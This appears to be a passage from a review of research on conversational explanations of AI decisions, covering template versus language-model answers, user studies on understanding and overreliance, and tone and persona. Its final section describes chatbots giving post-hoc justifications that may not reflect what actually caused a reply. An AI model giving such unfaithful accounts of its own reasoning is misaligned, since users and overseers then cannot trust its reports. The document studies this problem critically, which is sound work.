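*Beyond one-shot explanations* reviews systems that let users question an explanation. It covers 15 of the 1,339 publications found in a February 2023 search. Twelve of the systems answered "why" questions, but only one answered questions about how well the model performed. None could detect a false assumption in a question. For example, if a customer asked why the bank had counted her age against her when age had not affected the decision, the system would not correct her.

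The review found little evidence that these systems helped people do anything better. Most evaluations used questionnaires or explored how people behaved. Only one used an objective task, a treasure hunt with a robot that could explain its plans, and the explanations did not significantly improve performance. Fewer than a third of the participants felt they needed to ask for an explanation. In another study, people using a hotel recommender were often more curious about the hotels than about how the recommender worked.

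### Fixed sentences or a language model?

Most of the 15 systems filled in templates, such as "The most important detail was ___", and none wrote its answers freely. A template reports the method's result accurately if the program fills the gap correctly, but someone has to prepare one for every type of answer. The program must also recognise the many ways people phrase a question. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, estimated that letting people type their questions would have meant processing about 40,000 phrases for each new dataset. They used a menu of questions instead.

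A language model can interpret almost any question and adapt its answer to the conversation, but it can also misreport the explanation method's result, even if the method worked perfectly.

Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared template answers with answers written by a language model in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 excerpts from real conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk, each with the system's template answer, and had an OpenAI model write a new answer from the same explanation data. (The paper names the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.) Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5.

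| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the dialogue | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Useful | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factually correct | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factually correct, Shapley values only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both groups found the language model's answers more useful, but experts found them less correct, especially when the answers reported Shapley values. The original system had displayed these values as a bar chart, with the bars flipped so that positive ones always meant a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes interpreted the values as if the chart were a standard one. This error can lead a customer to think a detail counted against them when it counted in their favour. The model did much better when it only had to rephrase a written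 argument, and experts then rated its answers as correct as the templates (4.60 and 4.52).

Laypeople preferred the language model's answers to the templates even for Shapley values, where the model's errors were worst. However, the correctness ratings are rough. Raters agreed barely more than they would by chance, and the charts failed to display for some participants. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, so the preference might have been weaker with well-edited templates.

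### Does asking questions improve understanding?

Mindlin and colleagues tested understanding by having people predict a model's decisions. The model used details such as age and occupation to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made predictions without help, then studied several cases with explanations, and finally predicted the original cases again. One group got all the explanations at once in a written report. The other chose questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window.

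The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the group that chose questions did significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). That group's ratings of its own understanding were no higher, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

The result is less secure than it looks from the p-value, because Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded some people for justifying their final predictions with a detail added as a decoy. These people may have misunderstood the model, so excluding them could have removed some of the poorest learners, possibly more from one group than the other.

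People who improved most asked more questions than those who improved least. They typically began by asking about the most important details, then asked what would happen if a detail changed, but they rated these what-if answers the least useful. The comparison covers only the 15 people who improved most and the 15 who improved least, and more motivated people may both ask more and learn more.

Two experiments from Nanyang Technological University let people type whatever they wanted. In the first, Zhang and colleagues showed 120 people how three image classifiers had labelled the same five pictures. The labels were identical, but the explanations highlighted different parts of each picture. Participants had to use the highlights to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. Half of them then questioned what they thought was a chatbot, but a human expert wrote the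 replies. The other half reread the material. The conversations significantly improved people's choices, understanding and trust. Rereading did not, and it made people less willing to accept the explanations.

An expert tutor is likely to explain things better than a chatbot. The second experiment, *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested actual chatbots. Twenty people reread the material for 15 minutes, 20 questioned LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can interpret pictures, and 20 questioned a version of it the researchers had trained for the task. The model itself generated the training conversations, and a second program removed statements it classified as false. The table shows the published results averaged over four explanation methods.

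| | Best classifier chosen, before → after (%) | Own understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanations (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45 → 47 | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46 → 54 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| Specially trained version | 46 → 67 | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

Of the 358 questions participants asked, 168 were about the explanation they were shown, such as what its colours meant, and 87 were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is. The other 103 went further, such as what would happen if something hid part of the animal. A fixed text that covered all this would be far too long for most readers.

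In both experiments, people who asked questions got more information than people who reread the explanation, so the results can't show that asking itself helped. A third group could have read someone else's conversation to get the extra information without the chance to ask questions.

The trained chatbot was also wrong fairly often. Three raters checked 30 of its answers and judged about 83% of them factually correct, compared with 72% for LLaVA-1.5. Trust still rose, and the experiment did not measure whether people noticed the errors.

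The task also rewarded plausibility, because the researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible highlights. They acknowledge that such highlights do not always reflect how a classifier works. Participants therefore learned to favour sensible-looking explanations, which would mislead them whenever a convincing explanation was unfaithful.

### A chat window against a dashboard

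He and colleagues put their loan assistant to a harder test, in which 30% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also open the five explanations on a dashboard. A third got the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat, and a fourth used a chat that steered them towards the details they had relied on in their first decision. The fifth could type questions to an assistant that used GPT-4 to run the explanation methods and describe the results.

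| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct (%) | 62 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI (%) | 74 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 89 |
| Wrong first answer, switched to the AI's right one (%) | 35 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| Right first answer, kept when the AI was wrong (%) | 57 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 11 |

The last row shows the overreliance. When the AI contradicted their own right answer, people without explanations kept it more than half the time, but people who used the GPT-4 chat kept it only 11% of the time. Chat users agreed with the AI 15 percentage points more often than people without explanations, but made correct decisions barely more often.

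The dashboard alone reduced the figure from 57% to 29%, so most of this overreliance did not come from conversation. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard, but the two simpler chats were not. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that being able to explore explanations gives people an illusion of understanding. This would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

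The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with the chat than with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the AI more understandable and predictable with an explanation than without one, whether they used the dashboard or one of the simpler chats.

People who used the GPT-4 chat did significantly worse on the one objective measure of understanding, which compared the three details each person said had influenced their own decision with the details that most influenced the AI. The measure is imperfect because someone could understand the AI well and still base their own decision on different details.

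Sessions with the GPT-4 chat also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 without explanations.

These results are compatible with those of Mindlin and colleagues, whose participants benefited from choosing questions instead of reading a complete report. A dashboard also lets people choose, so the benefit may come from getting one relevant piece of information at a time, and the chat window itself may add little. More broadly, *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies, calls the evidence for the benefits of interactive explanations unclear.

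### Tone, timing and persona

These experiments used conversation mainly to deliver information. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) proposes studying its tone, its timing and the chatbot's persona as parts of the explanation. The paper describes Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app suggests that she speak to her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her blood pressure, how often she felt tired and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. The list is accurate, but it confuses her and she never mentions it to the doctor. The app could have given her one finding at a time and checked that she understood it before continuing.

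In another scenario, a tutoring program gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times. She is confused about which term to isolate first, and the explanation doesn't address this.

The scenarios are illustrations, so they can't show how much tone or timing matters. Mathur and Desai ask whether people understand or challenge the same facts differently when the agent is warm rather than authoritative. Researchers should include wrong explanations in such tests. The laypeople in the study by Feustel and colleagues preferred fluent answers that contained errors, and a friendlier tone could make errors even easier to accept.

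### "Why did you say that?"

When the bank customer asks a what-if question, the assistant can rerun the loan model and report the result. A chatbot asked about its own reply can't run a similar check unless a developer adds one. It writes new text that fits the conversation so far, and that text may not describe what caused the earlier reply. The hint tests showed that even reasoning written before an answer can omit an important influence, and an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer at all.

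Mathur and Desai give the example of David, who tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. The assistant recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it mentions the child and the outdoors. David can't tell from this answer whether those details determined the recommendation or the model picked them out of the conversation afterwards to justify it.

Asking more questions won't necessarily settle the matter. If the traveller asks, "Would you have offered me the 8:15 without the bicycle?", the railway's chatbot may well say yes, because that agrees with the rule it cited, but this answer is only a prediction. To test it, she would have to repeat the conversation without mentioning the bicycle, as the railway's engineers did.

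A developer could build this test into the chatbot, so that a what-if question reruns the conversation with the relevant message changed. For a question about sources, the chatbot could run a method such as ContextCite. Each answer would then be based on a measurement, much as with the loan assistants, but the language model could still misreport that measurement. The traveller could check the chatbot's summary if the screen showed the new reply or the highest-scoring sentences next to it.
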